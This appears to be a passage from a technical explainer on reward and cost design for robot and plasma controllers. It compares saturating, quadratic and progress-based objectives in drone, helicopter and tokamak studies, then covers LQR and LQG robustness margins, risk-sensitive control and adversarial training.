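The penalty's slope also decreases more slowly with distance than that of PILCO's cost. The penalty reaches half its maximum at about 2.7 metres. At 10 metres its slope is 0.14, or 7% of the slope at the goal. A PILCO-style curve with the same maximum and the same halfway distance would have a slope of 0.002 at 10 metres.

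In 40-second simulated tests, the drone hovered with some swaying, landed, and followed circles and a saddle-shaped path, all on three rotors. These results provide little evidence about the flat part of the curve, because every training episode began with the drone hovering at its goal, and it would have been many metres away only after losing control. Sharma and colleagues found that the reward also needed a penalty on changes in rotor speed. Without this penalty, the policy changed the rotor speeds too rapidly, and the drone stayed stable for the 10 seconds of a training episode but became unstable in longer tests.

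Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used almost the same curve at a very different scale. They trained controllers for the magnetic coils of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and tested them on the real machine. The reward depends on three errors. One is the average distance of the plasma's boundary from its target shape, another is the error in the position of its magnetic centre, and the last is the error in the position of the X-point, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself. Each error Δ, in centimetres, earns a reward of

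2/(1 + 19^(Δ/8))

The reward is 1 at zero error, 0.82 at 1 centimetre, 0.37 at 4 and 0.1 at 8. The formula equals 1 − tanh(0.184Δ), which is the drone's curve with nearly the same coefficient, but with Δ in centimetres instead of metres.

| Task | Slope at the target | Half of the maximum penalty at | Where training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO, cart-pole | zero | 29 cm | 1 m from the target |
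| Drone with a failed rotor | steep | 2.7 m | at the target |
| DIII-D plasma | steep | 3 cm | close to the target shape |

Of these three tasks, only the cart-pole requires the policy to learn to reach the target from the flat part of the curve. The plasma controller takes over when the shape is already nearly right, and a training episode ends if an error exceeds 16 centimetres. The reward is already below 0.01 at that distance, so its flatness hardly matters. Ending the episode still penalizes the policy, because the rewards are positive and it loses all the later ones. If the reward were the negative squared distance, ending the episode would stop the penalties, and a policy with large errors could benefit from failing sooner.

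Subbotin and colleagues combine the three rewards with a smooth function that gives most weight to the lowest. The usual version is an average in which each reward r has a weight of e^(−5r). If the boundary and the centre each earn 0.9 and the X-point earns 0.3, the combined reward is 0.35, compared with a plain average of 0.7. The policy therefore cannot make up for a badly placed X-point by perfecting the rest. A sum of squared errors also emphasises the largest error, but one very large error can swamp the others completely, whereas here each reward stays between 0 and 1. The function also emphasises current errors, which the simulator calculates, so it avoids PILCO's problem of chasing uncertain predictions.

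On the real tokamak, the second generation of controllers held the average boundary error to about 1.2 centimetres in most cases. Typical errors for the magnetic centre were 0.25 centimetres horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The X-point was accurate to 0.4 centimetres horizontally but was typically off by 4 centimetres vertically, even though the reward gives extra weight to the worst component. In simulation, the trained policies earned 70 to 80% of the maximum return, which corresponds to a steady error of only 1.1 to 1.7 centimetres. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to model mismatch. The X-point's position depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, and their training did not control that distribution.

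## Tracking a planned trajectory or rewarding progress

A helicopter flip or a lap of a race course has no single target position, so engineers often start by planning a *reference trajectory*, which gives the machine's position, speed and orientation at every moment. The controller then minimises the squared difference between the machine's actual state and the planned one. Because the plan determines how fast the machine should move, a squared penalty can produce very aggressive motion, as long as the machine can follow the plan.

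### Helicopter aerobatics with a quadratic cost

The strongest evidence for quadratic costs comes from a Stanford paper, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006). It describes a 6-kilogram radio-controlled helicopter that completed four manoeuvres no autonomous helicopter had flown before: a forward flip, a sideways roll at low speed, and two kinds of *funnel*, a fast sideways circle with either the tail or the nose pointing at the centre. The helicopter repeated the flips and rolls without pausing to hover, so it had to correct its errors while turning over.

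The controller came from *differential dynamic programming*, an extension of LQR to nonlinear systems. The algorithm approximates the helicopter's dynamics as linear around a motion, solves the resulting LQR problem, and repeats this around the improved motion. The reward had 24 squared terms covering deviations from the target trajectory, the control inputs, the change in each input since the last step, and accumulated errors.

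To choose 24 reward weights, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and tried *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for weights whose best policy resembles a demonstration. The intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so the group set the weights by hand, adjusting those for the quantities that differed most from the pilot's flight. Finding weights for a simulated flip took about an hour. The resulting controller oscillated on the real helicopter, unlike the pilot's flips, so the group increased the penalty on input changes.

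That penalty suited the funnels, but flips and rolls need some fast input changes. The group therefore calculated an ideal input sequence first and then penalised only departures from it. Violent movements that are part of the plan are not penalised, which avoids the slowness that the effort penalty caused in the point-mass example.

In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter flew around a circle 5 metres in radius at 5.3 metres per second for 80 seconds. Over twelve circuits, the root-mean-square error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most. Without the accumulated-error term for heading, heading errors grew to between 20 and 40 degrees, and the controllers often failed completely because their linear model no longer matched the helicopter's orientation.

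### Finding a trajectory that the helicopter can fly

A helicopter cannot flip exactly in place because, when it is on its side, its rotor pushes sideways and nothing holds it up. The group wrote the target trajectories for the first flips and rolls by hand, and these were so far from flyable that the optimisation diverged. To make it converge, they began with artificial dynamics under which the helicopter followed the target automatically, then gradually changed them into the real dynamics.

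Abbeel, Coates and Ng later inferred the target from a pilot's demonstrations instead (*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, 2010). The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers used roughly the best five flights. Simply averaging them would not work, because the pilot never flies at exactly the same pace twice. If the helicopter is upright in one recording and upside down in another at the same moment, the average matches neither.

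Their algorithm treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of one hidden, intended trajectory, with its timing stretched or compressed. It alternates between aligning the recordings in time and estimating how noisy they are, then picks the most likely hidden trajectory, which must roughly obey the helicopter's dynamics. The designers can also add the kind of advice a novice pilot would get, such as that a loop should stay in a vertical plane.

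The aligned recordings also improved the dynamics model. A general model of the helicopter mispredicted vertical acceleration by up to 3 g during some manoeuvres, so the algorithm learned separate corrections for each part of the trajectory.

With this method, the helicopter flew loops, stall turns, fast backward funnels and two complete airshows, which combined many such manoeuvres. Using data from autonomous flights reduced the position error in the first airshow from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The helicopter also landed without damage in all 25 attempts with its engine disabled. With a modified controller, it flew *chaos*, a manoeuvre in which a helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis at 320 degrees per second.

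All these controllers minimised a quadratic cost. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked, probably because the inferred trajectory was so close to one the helicopter could fly. Hand-written trajectories often weren't. In the *tic-toc*, the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down clock pendulum. Extensive attempts to fly this manoeuvre along a hand-written trajectory all failed, whereas the inferred trajectory worked on the first attempt.

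The newer method also halved the spread in position during rolls, from about 4.6 to 2.3 metres. It used both a better dynamics model and a better trajectory, and their contributions cannot be separated in this comparison. The failed and successful attempts both used squared errors, so squaring cannot explain the difference between them. The results fit Athans's argument for squaring small departures from a good plan.

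### Three objectives for the same race

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in order, as quickly as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three objectives for this task.

The first is *trajectory tracking*. A computer spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight for a model of the drone. In the air, a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and minimises, over that horizon, the sum of

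(x − x_ref)′Q(x − x_ref) + (u − u_ref)′R(u − u_ref)

Here x_ref and u_ref are the planned state and command at each moment. Repeated short-range planning of this kind is called *model predictive control* (MPC). Since the cost penalizes deviation from the planned command, not the size of the command itself, it does not favor gentle flight.

The second objective is *contouring control*, which keeps the planned path but drops its times. With e for the deviation from the path and ω for the drone's rotation rates, the cost over the horizon is

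sum of (e′Qe + ω′Rω) − μθ

where θ is the distance covered along the path and the weight μ sets how much speed is worth relative to accuracy. The path can come from a much simpler calculation. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021), which introduced this version of the controller, notes that it needs only a smooth path through space, while standard MPC needs a trajectory that the drone can actually fly.

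The third objective, *gate progress*, uses no planned path at all. At each step the policy receives

reward = previous distance to the gate − current distance to the gate − 0.01‖ω‖

The distances are measured to the centre of the next gate, and once the drone has passed it, the following gate becomes the target. A collision subtracts 10 from the reward and finishing adds 10. If the drone flies straight at a gate at 20 metres per second and receives a reward every hundredth of a second, it gets 0.2 for progress at each step, whether the gate is 20 metres away or 2. Rotating at 10 radians per second subtracts 0.1 per step. The progress rewards for a gate add up to the same total at any speed, so the incentive to fly fast comes from discounting and from passing more gates in an episode of fixed length.

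Song and colleagues trained the gate-progress policy with PPO. Its inputs were the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the corners of the next two gates. During training, they started the drone at points all around the track, because a drone that always began at the start line would crash early and rarely reach the later gates.

### Lap times and crashes

The group designed all three controllers with the same simple model of the drone, then tested them on that *nominal* model, on a *realistic* simulation with detailed propeller aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The simulated tests started from 50 random positions and included a 40-millisecond delay. Even the nominal test varied thrust and drag at random to imitate a weakening battery and unknown air resistance.

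| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learning on gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

When trajectory tracking worked, it gave the fastest laps, about 4% faster than the learned policy on the nominal drone. But on the real drone, it crashed immediately after launch. By the definitions used earlier, tracking was the most aggressive of the three controllers and the least robust, the opposite of what we would expect if squared errors made controllers timid.

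The gate-progress policy later flew a more powerful drone, whose thrust was up to 12 times its weight. It completed all 15 test laps on one track, with a top speed of 108 kilometres per hour. On another track, it recorded better lap times than three professional pilots. Its advantages over them included nearly perfect position measurements from a motion-capture system and a shorter reaction delay.

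The complete systems compared in the table differ in more than their objectives. For instance, the learned policy could train with randomly varied thrust and drag, which changes what the best policy is. Song and colleagues therefore ran two narrower comparisons.

### Changing the optimiser, then the objective

The first comparison kept the quadratic tracking cost and its weights, and changed only the optimiser, from MPC to reinforcement learning. Both controllers achieved the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds on the nominal drone but performed badly on the realistic one, so switching to reinforcement learning did not remove the fragility. Reinforcement learning was also no better at minimising this cost, as in Wang and colleagues' driving experiments. The learned policy had a higher average tracking cost than MPC on both simulated drones.

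The second comparison kept the learning algorithm and changed the objective. One policy learned to track the time-optimal trajectory and the other to maximise gate progress. Both flew well on the nominal drone, but the tracking policy failed on the realistic drone, while the gate-progress policy still passed every gate with low lap times. Domain randomisation cannot explain this difference, because neither policy was trained with it. Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning outperformed optimal control because it optimised a better objective.

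The experiment supports that conclusion for the two objectives as wholes, but they differ in several ways at once:

- Tracking squares its errors, while gate progress uses plain distance.
- Tracking has a timetable.
- Tracking specifies a velocity and an orientation at every moment, while gate progress leaves both to the policy.
- Gate progress has an explicit penalty for collisions.
- The time-optimal trajectory passes closer to the edges of the gates.

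The last two differences matter a lot in a race. Suppose the planned path passes 30 centimetres inside a gate's edge. Drifting 25 centimetres towards the middle of the gate is harmless, but drifting as far the other way nearly causes a crash. A tracking cost penalises both equally, whether it uses the squared or the absolute error. Song and colleagues found this pattern when they moved a simulated drone around in front of one gate and plotted how each objective scored its position. The tracking objective gave better scores to positions near the reference state, while the gate-progress policy's critic gave low values to positions near the gate's border.

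### Separating the square from the timetable

A time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind has no spare thrust to catch up. For example, to travel 100 metres in one dimension as fast as possible, the point mass accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for 10 seconds and then brakes at the same rate for another 10. If the real motor can accelerate and brake at only 95% of that rate, then after 10 seconds at full power the mass is 2.5 metres behind the plan and half a metre per second too slow.

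A controller without a timetable can begin braking at the 50-metre mark and stop exactly on the target after 20.5 seconds. If the controller is penalised for the distance between the mass and its planned position, it does better to brake later, which reduces the lag but makes the mass overshoot the target. An approximate calculation of the best braking point gives an overshoot of about 1 metre with a penalty on absolute distance and about 1.4 metres with a penalty on squared distance. The timetable causes the overshoot in both cases, and squaring makes it somewhat worse.

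Leaving some power in reserve solves the problem but makes the trip slower. If the plan uses only 90% of the nominal power, the weakened motor can follow it exactly and arrive after 21.1 seconds. A full-strength motor following the same plan also takes 21.1 seconds, though it could finish in 20.

Tests on real drones show the same pattern. Song and colleagues report that Foehn and colleagues had earlier planned a trajectory using a lower thrust limit than the drone could deliver. Tracking then succeeded every time, but the lap took 6.12 seconds, 14% longer than with the learned policy. The next table compares this result with the others.

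| Drone controller | Squares its errors | Fixed timetable | Real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, plan at full thrust | yes | yes | 0% success |
| Tracking, plan at reduced thrust | yes | yes | 100%, 6.12 s |
| Contouring control | yes | no | 50%, 5.54 s |
| Learning on gate progress | no | no | 85%, 5.35 s |

The first two rows use the same kind of cost, but the success rate rises from 0 to 100% when the plan leaves spare thrust, so a squared tracking cost alone does not make a drone crash. The helicopter is another example. Its controllers used squared errors and a timetable, but the plan came from flights by a pilot who presumably needed some control power in reserve to correct his own mistakes.

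The third row suggests that removing the timetable helps even when the errors remain squared. This comparison is less controlled, because contouring control also used a different path and an expert had to tune it at the track. According to Song and colleagues, it crashed into gates or flew too slowly when poorly tuned, and an earlier team had to accept an average lap of 5.8 seconds to make it robust.

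Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, traced much of this difficulty to how contouring control handles gates. The earlier version raises the penalty for leaving the path near each gate, but a large enough gain in progress can still outweigh it. They instead constrained the drone to a tunnel that is wide between gates and narrows to fit through each one. They also corrected the drone's model with data from real flights and used an automatic search to tune the controller for short laps.

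Krinner and colleagues report that the new controller avoided every gate collision in simulation and in real flights, at more than 80 kilometres per hour, with lap times similar to those of the best learned policy. This weakens the broader claim that optimal control is at a disadvantage because it plans a path first. Their controller still follows a centre line, and the cost it builds on still squares the deviation from the path, but with the tunnel, avoiding a gate collision no longer depends on the size of a penalty. The result shows that a model-based controller can match the learned one, but because they made three changes together, it doesn't show which change was responsible.

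### Flips without a planned trajectory

A more recent controller performs flips without the reference trajectory that the helicopter needed. Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TACO*, trained one policy to make a 460-gram drone hover, circle a point and flip. A number in the policy's input selects the task. For a flip, another input gives the remaining rotation, and the policy determines the motion.

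The reward multiplies several factors, each built from terms of the form

1 / (1 + λx²)

where x is an error and λ sets the width of the curve. The curve resembles PILCO's cost turned upside down, but it levels off much more slowly. With λ = 1, chosen here for illustration, a drone with a full turn left to make (6.28 radians) still gains 0.008 per radian. A PILCO-style curve that reaches its halfway point at the same distance would offer less than a billionth. Yin and colleagues can also add several terms with different values of λ, which combines a wide curve with a narrow one.

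The reward for a flip has three factors:

reward = r(position error) × r(tilt of the flip axis) × r(rotation remaining)

The second factor measures only whether the axis of the flip points the right way, so it does not penalize the drone just for being upside down. Because the factors are multiplied, a drone that drifts far enough to halve the position factor gets only half the reward for completing the flip. If the rewards were added instead, the drone would get the full reward for rotation however far it had drifted. Unlike the reward for gate progress, this reward depends at every step on how much rotation remains, and is higher when less remains, so a drone that flips faster receives the higher reward for longer.

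On the real drone, the policy completed 14 consecutive flips in 6.6 seconds on commands from a human operator, keeping sideways movement out of the plane of the flip to about 5 centimetres. Yin and colleagues say that earlier drones typically climbed first, flipped while losing height and then stabilised, whereas theirs flies something closer to a very small loop and can flip again without pausing. They believe they are the first to achieve multiple flips with reinforcement learning. Abbeel and colleagues also described their 2006 helicopter controller as reinforcement learning, although they calculated it from a model instead of training a neural network.

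Yin and colleagues also compared their policy with an MPC tracker on circular flights. Their reward for circling penalises errors in height, radius, speed and heading, but does not specify where on the circle the drone should be at any time. At 3 metres per second, the policy's typical radius error was about 4 centimetres, compared with 18 for the tracker. Its speed error was 0.09 metres per second, compared with 0.60. The policy had the smaller speed error in all eight tests listed and the smaller radius error in seven.

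When the planned circle had no gradual entry, the tracker was also more likely to accelerate suddenly and crash. Yin and colleagues think their own policy avoided this because its training began from many different states. Another possible explanation is that a plan that starts at full speed immediately leaves a hovering drone behind. The results show that a levelling-off reward can produce precise aerobatics, but not that a squared one would have failed, because the tracker was a linear MPC with a separate attitude controller and the study did not train its own policy with a squared reward.

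The group also put considerable work into transferring the policy to the real drone. They measured the drone's dynamics and limited how sharply the network's output could change with its input. Without this limit, the throttle fluctuated more in real flight.

### Drone races in 2025 and 2026

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won the main time trial at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Song and colleagues' drone had relied on motion capture, but this one used a single onboard camera and motion sensors. Its best time for two laps of an 11-gate track was 16.56 seconds, and it reached 100 kilometres per hour.

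A single small neural network turned the drone's estimated state into motor commands 500 times a second, with no separate controller tracking a trajectory. The reward terms that Bahnam and colleagues list include progress, passing gates, rotation rates, perception, changes in the motor commands and crashes. This reward has more terms than the gate-progress formula of 2023, and the extra terms deal with problems that a drone with perfect position measurements does not have.

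The team trained a range of networks for the competition and found a clear trade-off between speed and reliability, which dropping the planned trajectory evidently did not remove. They named each network after its best time, from M16 to M23. The slowest, M23, succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or development problems. The fastest, M16, won its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, but the published results list no finishing time for either competitor in the final.

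Each network succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, even when the physical parameters varied by up to 30%. The simulations predicted real lap times well but real crashes less well, because they did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision-based position estimate. A better reward function would not have corrected this inaccuracy.

The victory was also not typical of the AI teams' drones. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that most of them, including the one it describes, could not compete with the human champions.

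*SkyDreamer* (2025) gives a fuller description of its reward, which resembles one from earlier work by Ferede, a lead author of *MonoRace*. The reward combines progress towards the next gate, a penalty on rotation rates and a bonus for passing through each gate. The bonus is highest at the centre of the gate and falls linearly to zero at the edge, so moving 10 centimetres closer to the centre increases it by the same amount anywhere in the opening. A squared penalty would put most of the incentive near the edges. The designers also placed invisible gates just before and after each real one, with the same bonus, to account for the thickness of the gate and the size of the drone.

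Progress towards a gate is only a proxy for winning a race. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) instead rewarded simulated drones for winning head-to-head races, with no separate reward for progress or speed. The drones still learned to fly fast and use racing tactics. Their policies outperformed ones trained on progress, particularly on complicated tracks, and transferred more reliably to real drones. Both kinds of policy used the same simulator, random variations, network structure and hardware. The reward may not explain all of the improvement, however, because training against an opponent may also help.

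## What a squared cost does and does not do for robustness

In control theory, controllers that minimise a quadratic cost have a reputation for tolerating model errors, but the racing drone that tracked its plan with such a cost crashed as soon as it launched. The reputation comes from a theorem about LQR, and few learned controllers meet the theorem's strict conditions.

### The margins of an LQR controller

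Engineers measure tolerance to model errors with two numbers. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the machine's response to a command can differ from the model without the machine becoming unstable. A motor 30% weaker than expected has a factor of 0.7. The *phase margin* is the largest lag the control loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle. A lag of 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle, or a sixth of a second for an oscillation that repeats once per second.

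Safonov and Athans (1977) showed in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* that LQR controllers tolerate large errors in gain and phase, even in machines with several motors. The machine stays stable if its response to commands falls by up to half or rises by any amount, or if the loop has a phase error of up to 60 degrees.

The gain margin follows from a short argument. Let V be the total remaining cost under the best policy. If the motor works as modelled, V falls at a rate equal to the current cost, which is the state penalty plus ρu². At the best command, a slightly stronger push would raise the effort penalty exactly as fast as it speeds up the fall in V. Each extra unit of command therefore makes V fall faster by 2ρu. If the motor multiplies every command by m, the extra command is (m − 1)u, and V falls at the rate

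state penalty + (2m − 1)ρu²

This rate stays positive as long as m is at least one half, so the machine keeps approaching its target.

The argument uses the squared effort penalty, but it does not need the penalty on distance to the target to be squared. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, proved the same margins for nonlinear machines whose motion depends linearly on the command, with state penalties that need not be quadratic. A steeper effort penalty weakens the guarantee, and with effort raised to the fourth power, the guarantee covers only a 25% loss of motor strength.

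The limit of one half cannot be improved in general. Suppose a machine's error x grows at a rate equal to x, and the objective penalizes effort so heavily that the controller uses as little as it can to bring the error to zero. The best command is then −2x. A motor at half strength delivers −x, which holds the error constant instead of shrinking it.

### Conditions on the guarantee

*Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) sets out the conditions for the robustness guarantee. The controller must measure the whole state. If there are several motors, the effort weights must form a diagonal matrix, and the paper gives an example in which off-diagonal weights make the margin arbitrarily small. The guarantee covers errors in gain or in phase, but not both at once.

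A motor at its limit can easily break the guarantee, because it delivers only a fraction of the command. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that this research began with the automatic depth controller for the Trident submarine, which became unstable when one of its two actuators saturated. The point mass, by contrast, eventually settles with any positive motor strength, but a weaker motor can still make it perform worse than designed. At half strength, its overshoot rises from 4% to 16%.

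Discounting weakens the argument too, because it adds a positive term to the rate of change of V. Updating the command at intervals also weakens it. Suppose each command u moves a machine from x to x + u, and the objective barely penalizes effort. The best command is −x, which removes the error in one step. If the motor is more than twice as strong as expected, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the errors grow.

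Even when the guarantee holds, a phase margin in degrees is a poor guide to how many seconds of delay the machine can tolerate. The table gives the exact values for the point mass.

| Effort penalty ρ | Settling time | Phase margin | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 s | 65.5° | 7.4 s |
| 1 | 6 s | 65.5° | 0.74 s |
| 0.000001 | 0.19 s | 65.5° | 0.023 s |

The tolerable delay is always about an eighth of the settling time, so lowering the effort penalty makes the controller faster but more sensitive to delay, although its phase margin stays the same. With the smallest penalty, the tolerable delay is barely longer than one 0.02-second control step.

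### Doyle's counterexample

Most machines cannot measure their whole state. The standard solution combines LQR with a *Kalman filter*, which runs a model of the machine alongside the real one and corrects the model's state whenever its predictions differ from the measurements. Engineers call the combination *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reported that LQG control has no guaranteed margins.

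Doyle's example has two state variables, and the controller measures only the first. With primes for rates of change, the equations are

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

measurement = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of strength σ and v is measurement noise of strength 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The best command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, and the filter corrects both estimates by d times its prediction error, where

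f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now suppose the motor multiplies each command by m, while the filter still assumes that m is 1. Doyle shows that the machine can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

so m must be less than 1 + 1/(df). A second condition limits how far m can fall. The next table gives the full stable range, with the range for the same machine under LQR with both states measured.

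| q and σ | Stable range of m, both states measured | Stable range of m, states estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.47 | 0.92 to 1.056 |
| 100 | above 0.16 | 0.94 to 1.007 |
| 10,000 | above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

The margin shrinks toward zero as the product df grows. If the motor is 1% too strong, it pushes the machine slightly harder than the filter predicts. A large f makes the commands larger, which increases this discrepancy, and a large d makes the filter respond to it more strongly. Neither gain can be less than 4, so in this example the machine cannot tolerate a motor more than 6.25% too strong, whatever the values of q and σ.

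Doyle points out that engineers often lowered the effort weight or assumed more noise to make a design less sensitive, and that both changes reduce the margin here. He adds that similar examples exist for machines that are stable without control.

A learned policy that infers velocity from past positions is also estimating part of its state. Training it with a squared cost does not guarantee any robustness margin either.

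### What the margin costs

Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious disturbances. Suppose q and σ are 1, but the designer designs the filter as if all disturbances entered through the motor and were much stronger than the real ones. The filter then relies less on its model and more on the measurements. The table shows the resulting stable range and the average cost when the motor is exactly as modelled.

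| Disturbance assumed by the filter | Stable range of m | Average cost per second at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.92 to 1.06 | 401 |
| Through the motor, strength 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 1,019 |
| Through the motor, strength 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.46 | 10,990 |
| Through the motor, strength 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | 240,000 |

The last filter restores nearly the whole LQR margin for weaker motors and much of it for stronger ones, but the average cost is about 600 times higher because the controller reacts to measurement noise. The second row is a more reasonable compromise, at 2.5 times the cost. Few machines are as difficult to control as Doyle's, so these ratios are not typical.

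Changing the size of q never helps much, but changing which variable the cost function penalises can also restore the margin. This example is symmetrical between control and estimation, so penalising 1,000,000x₁² instead of (x₁ + x₂)², with the original filter, gives the same stable range as the last row at the same average cost, still measured with the original formula.

### Random disturbances and uncertain motors

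Training in a simulator with random disturbances might seem an obvious way to make a controller robust. With a quadratic cost and a linear machine, it may not change the best policy at all. Suppose a command u moves the machine from x to x + u + w, where w is a random push with mean zero and variance s². The expected squared error is

(x + u)² + s²

The noise adds s² to the expected cost whatever the controller does, so the best command is the same as without noise. Over many steps, the remaining cost is still a quadratic function plus a constant, so the same argument applies at every step. The best policy therefore acts on the average prediction as if it were certain, a property called *certainty equivalence*. An absolute penalty combined with a squared effort penalty lacks this property, because noise rounds off the sharp corner at the target and weakens the incentive to correct small errors.

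Uncertainty about the motor does change the policy. Suppose the next state is x + bu, where b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With the command u = −kx, the expected squared error is x² times

(1 − k)² + 0.25k²

If b were always 1, the best gain k would be 1. Because b is uncertain, the best gain is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Lowering k from 1 to 0.8 reduces the expected squared error from 0.25x² to 0.20x², but a machine with exactly average strength (b = 1) then keeps 20% of its error after one step instead of none.

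The term 0.25k² has the same form as a squared effort penalty with a weight of 0.25. A larger command increases the uncertain part of the response, so uncertainty about the motor penalises effort even if the reward has no effort term.

Domain randomisation can change the policy even when the reward formula stays the same, because training maximises the average return over the simulated machines. The range of machines and their probabilities are therefore part of the objective. Widening the range of motor strengths, for example, in effect raises the effort penalty.

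Objectives that don't square the error can also produce this caution. For each of four objectives, the table below shows the best gain and the share of the error left after one step, assuming b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. A minus sign means overshoot.

| Objective | Best gain | Error left, b = 0.5 | Error left, b = 1 | Error left, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, b assumed to be 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% | −50% |
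| Average squared error | 0.8 | 60% | 20% | −20% |
| Average absolute error | 0.67 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Smallest worst error | 1 | 50% | 0% | −50% |

Here the absolute error produces the most cautious policy, and preparing for the worst case gives the same gain as ignoring the uncertainty.

Much of the caution is unnecessary if b stays constant during an episode and the policy has memory. After the first command, the policy can compare the change in x with the command, calculate b and remove the rest of the error in the next step. Randomised training can therefore produce a policy that adapts to each machine, but only if the policy receives enough information to tell the machines apart.

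Suppose b changes unpredictably at every step, and the error would multiply by a at each step without control. With the best gain, the expected squared error multiplies by 0.2a² per step, so it grows under any policy if a exceeds about 2.24. The designer then needs a more predictable motor or more frequent control.

The same idea can improve LQG. In 1986, Bernstein and Greeley designed controllers for noise that scales with the state, the command or the measurement. Noise that scales with the command is equivalent to a motor whose gain varies. On an example with a vanishing margin, their method produced increasingly robust controllers.

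### Penalising rare, large costs

A designer can also make the policy respond to random pushes by changing how the objective treats large total costs. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, minimised the expected value of an exponential function of a quadratic cost:

expected value of exp(θ/2 × total cost)

A positive θ makes this objective *risk-averse*, because the exponential grows so quickly that one very high-cost outcome can outweigh many low-cost ones. A negative θ makes it risk-seeking and gives an exponential of the same shape as PILCO's saturating cost, which favoured uncertainty far from the target.

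Jacobson found that the best policy is still linear, but that its gains depend on the noise, so certainty equivalence no longer holds. The one-step machine shows how. Let the cost be ρu² plus the squared error after a random push with a normal distribution and variance s². Minimising the expected exponential is equivalent to minimising

ρu² + (x + u)² / (1 − θs²)

and the best gain is

k = 1 / (1 + ρ(1 − θs²))

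With ρ = 1, the gain is 0.5 if θ is zero, 0.67 if θs² is 0.5, and 0.91 if θs² is 0.9. Once θs² reaches 1, the expected value is infinite for every command, so the objective can no longer be used to rank policies.

Risk aversion makes this controller more forceful. The motor is reliable and the danger comes from outside pushes, so it is best to keep the machine closer to its target, whereas the uncertain motor called for gentler commands. A controller designed to resist gusts of wind may therefore be faster than an ordinary LQR controller and tolerate less delay.

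### Training against an adversary

A *minimax* objective replaces chance with an opponent that chooses the most damaging disturbance. The opponent needs some restriction, or it would simply push infinitely hard. In the usual formulation, it pays a penalty of η²w² for a disturbance w. On the one-step machine, it maximises

(x + u + w)² − η²w²

The opponent's best push is (x + u)/(η² − 1), provided η exceeds 1. Substituting this into the cost gives

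ρu² + (x + u)² / (1 − 1/η²)

This is the risk-averse objective with θs² replaced by 1/η². Lowering the opponent's penalty has the same effect on the policy as raising risk aversion.

Jacobson proved a more general version of this connection between exponential costs and games. *Generalised risk-sensitive control with full and partial state observation* also shows the connection in its matrix equation for the gains, where the noise appears as a second actuator whose effect has the opposite sign to the controller's.

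With a quadratic cost and no discounting, the minimax problem is a form of *H-infinity control*, which limits how much the system can amplify a disturbance. The limit holds when the accumulated squared error is at most η² times the accumulated squared disturbance. For linear machines, engineers can calculate the controller from a matrix equation, but for nonlinear ones the exact calculation is usually too difficult.

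### A quadrotor trained against disturbances

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, used reinforcement learning to approximate the solution for a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. They trained two neural networks together. One sets the speeds of the four motors to reduce the cost, while the other chooses a force on the drone to increase it. Shared critics estimate the total cost of each combination of state, motor command and disturbance. The algorithm adjusts η during training, raising it when the estimated total is positive and lowering it when negative.

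The cost penalises the squared errors in position and velocity and the squared tilt and heading angles. It also has a constant bonus per step and a large penalty if the drone strays 5 metres from its target or tips past 90 degrees. Lee and Lee compared their algorithm, RDDPG, with four standard ones that minimised the same cost without an opponent. They tested each policy in 500 episodes on three flight paths, in random winds with four different maximum speeds. The table gives the average cost on the first path. Lower is better, and the bonus makes some values negative.

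| Maximum wind | RDDPG | DDPG | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | −9.20 | −7.63 | −7.42 | −4.25 | 19.26 |
| 10 m/s | −9.00 | −7.41 | −7.16 | 0.45 | 22.89 |
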